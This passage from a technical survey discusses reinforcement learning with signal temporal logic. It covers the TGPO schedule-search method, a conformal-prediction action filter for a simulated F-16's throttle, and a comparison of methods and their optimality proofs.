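The formula F[0,160] A ∧ F[0,160] B leaves open when, and in which order, the robot should visit A and B. Once someone decides on A at step 35 and B at step 120, the task becomes a simple sequence of goals. Meng, Chen and Fan (2025), in *TGPO*, let the agent search for such a schedule while it learns to carry schedules out. (TGPO stands for temporal grounded policy optimisation.)

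The method breaks the formula into conditions to meet at a chosen moment and conditions to maintain over an interval. The agent then works through the goals in order. Its state contains the time, the number of goals reached, a flag for goals where it has to stay, and one bit for each region it must avoid. Each step's reward depends on the agent's margin for the current goal. The agent also gets a bonus for each goal reached, another for finishing without a violation, and a penalty if it enters a forbidden region.

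TGPO searches for good schedules using the critic, a network that PPO already trains to predict the agent's return. The search repeatedly moves one chosen time by a single step. It always keeps a change that raises the predicted return, and it keeps a change that lowers the prediction by d with probability e^(−d), which helps it escape schedules that are only locally good. The training batches also include random schedules and some of the best from earlier runs. After training, the agent follows the schedule with the highest predicted return.

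An experiment with a point robot in a plane measured how much each part matters:

| What the agent stores | Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Time and flags | Robustness degree only | 12% |
| Time and flags | Degree and penalties | 47% |
| Time and flags | Degree, penalties and distance | 85% |
| Time only | Degree, penalties and distance | 48% |
| Neither | Degree, penalties and distance | 11% |
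| Time and flags | All rewards | 89% |

The agent almost always fails if it has too little memory or if the robustness degree is its only reward. So solving one problem does not help much unless the other is solved too.

Schedules from the search alone gave a success rate of only 54%, compared with 80% for random schedules alone, probably because the critic is unreliable early in training and the agent then stops exploring. The 89% came from mixing all three sources.

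Meng and colleagues tested ten formulas on each of five systems, with seven training runs per formula. TGPO succeeded in 86% of cases on a simulated quadrotor and in 62% on a four-legged robot with 29 state variables, where most competing methods stayed below 10%. On the point robot, TGPO did slightly better at 100 steps than an agent that stored its whole history, with 88% success against 84%. Its success rate stayed high when the researchers extended the task to 1,000 steps.

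The method handles neither "or" nor an "eventually" inside an "always". This rules out the repeated-visits task, because the robot would need a separate visit time for each region at each moment. With two regions and 13 moments, it would have to choose 26 visit times, while the largest formula in the tests had five. The agent also fixes its schedule at the start, and the method as described does not search for a new one during the run. In an environment with more randomness, a new schedule might help a robot that falls behind.

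### Allowing for wrong predictions

A policy that works in training may fail when conditions change. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, Beirami and Islam (2026) use STL to correct a trained policy's actions instead of putting STL in the reward. Their agent controls the throttle of a simulated F-16, and the formula requires the airspeed to stay close to a target during the last seconds of a 60-second flight.

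A simple linear model predicts the next airspeed. A technique called conformal prediction uses flight data that was not used to fit the model to find a bound q that 70% of the model's errors on this data do not exceed. If new flights resemble the old ones, the true airspeed will be within q of the prediction at least 70% of the time, whatever the distribution of the errors. Before each action, a program looks six steps ahead and computes the lowest robustness degree within these error bounds. It picks a throttle setting that keeps this degree positive if there is one, and otherwise the setting with the highest degree.

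| Test conditions | Policy alone | With simple filter | With conformal program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 5% band | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mild disturbance, 4% band | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Moderate disturbance, 3% band | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Strong disturbance, 2% band | 60% | 75% | 95% |

Each figure comes from 20 flights. Under the strongest disturbance, the conformal program succeeded in 19 flights, the simple filter in 15, and the policy alone in 12. The program's lead over the policy alone is unlikely to be chance, but its lead over the filter could easily be chance. The filter only limits how fast the throttle can change and does not check the formula. The program also made the aircraft slower to respond. After a change of target speed in normal conditions, the airspeed took 6.3 seconds to settle, compared with 2.3 seconds for the policy alone.

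The 95% was measured in tests, and the method does not guarantee it. A 70% chance that the error at one step stays within bounds gives little assurance about all six steps. If the errors were independent, all six would stay within bounds only about 12% of the time. The calibration data also came from normal flights, while the strongest test changed the aerodynamic model, so even the 70% may not hold in that test. Beirami and Islam mention that widening the error bounds can account for such changes.

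### How the methods compare

| Method | What the agent stores besides its current state | Formulas covered | What the paper proves | Largest task shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | One counter per inner formula | Two temporal layers, no "until" | A performance bound, but the proof is faulty | Grid of 36 cells |
| Reward machine with clocks | Up to 50 clock readings, with weights | All of STL in principle | Certain success if the return is exactly 1 | Robot hand, 500 steps |
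| STL on transitions | Machine state and current degrees | Any formula the monitor accepts, preferably short | Nothing about the learned policy | 12 by 12 grid, cart-pole and motorway driving |
| New scoring rule | Nothing | "And", "or", "always", "eventually" | Properties of the score only | Humanoid with 376 inputs |
| Tube reward | The time | Any formula with a known tube | Success if the path never leaves the tube | Wheeled robot, 35 seconds |
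| TGPO | Time, progress and flags | No "or", no "eventually" inside "always" | Nothing about the learned policy | Four-legged robot, 200 steps |
| Conformal program | Previous throttle setting | One formula about airspeed | No bound for the whole formula | Engine model with two state variables |

The results do not show which method is best, because the papers test different tasks. Three papers use a cart-pole, but in one the cart visits two distant targets in order, in another it visits two nearby regions and stays in the second, and in the third it also has to swing the pole up from a hanging position. The papers also report different kinds of results, including satisfaction rates, average rewards, distances and single example runs.

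The papers also compare against different methods. Only Meng and colleagues tested their method against another in the table, the flag method, and they had to rebuild it with PPO because the original uses a Q-learning table. They also rebuilt the history method, storing the whole run and giving the robustness degree as the reward at the end, so its poor results on hard tasks are weak evidence about the 2016 rewards. Their comparison favours the competitors in one respect, because each competitor's result was the best of ten attempts per starting position, while TGPO had one attempt.

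### Is there still a proof of optimality?

None of these methods has a valid proof that the learned policy maximises satisfaction probability or expected robustness. Venkataraman and colleagues state a bound on the loss in satisfaction probability, but their proof contains the same error as the 2016 proof. Meng and colleagues say their method is not guaranteed to find the best policy.

For small tasks with two temporal layers, a designer can get a convergence proof by combining the flags with the exact reward of Kalagarla and colleagues. The expected value of that reward is the satisfaction probability. The repeated-visits task with h = 2 has 324 states with flags. Adding a flag that records whether any check has failed and a counter for the 13 checks raises this to 8,424. Because the task always ends after a fixed number of steps, tabular Q-learning converges to the best policy without discounting,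 under the usual conditions.

But this reward comes only at the end of a successful run, so the agent again has to succeed by chance before it learns anything. The exact reward for expected robustness can come earlier, but it depends on the margins, which the flags do not store.
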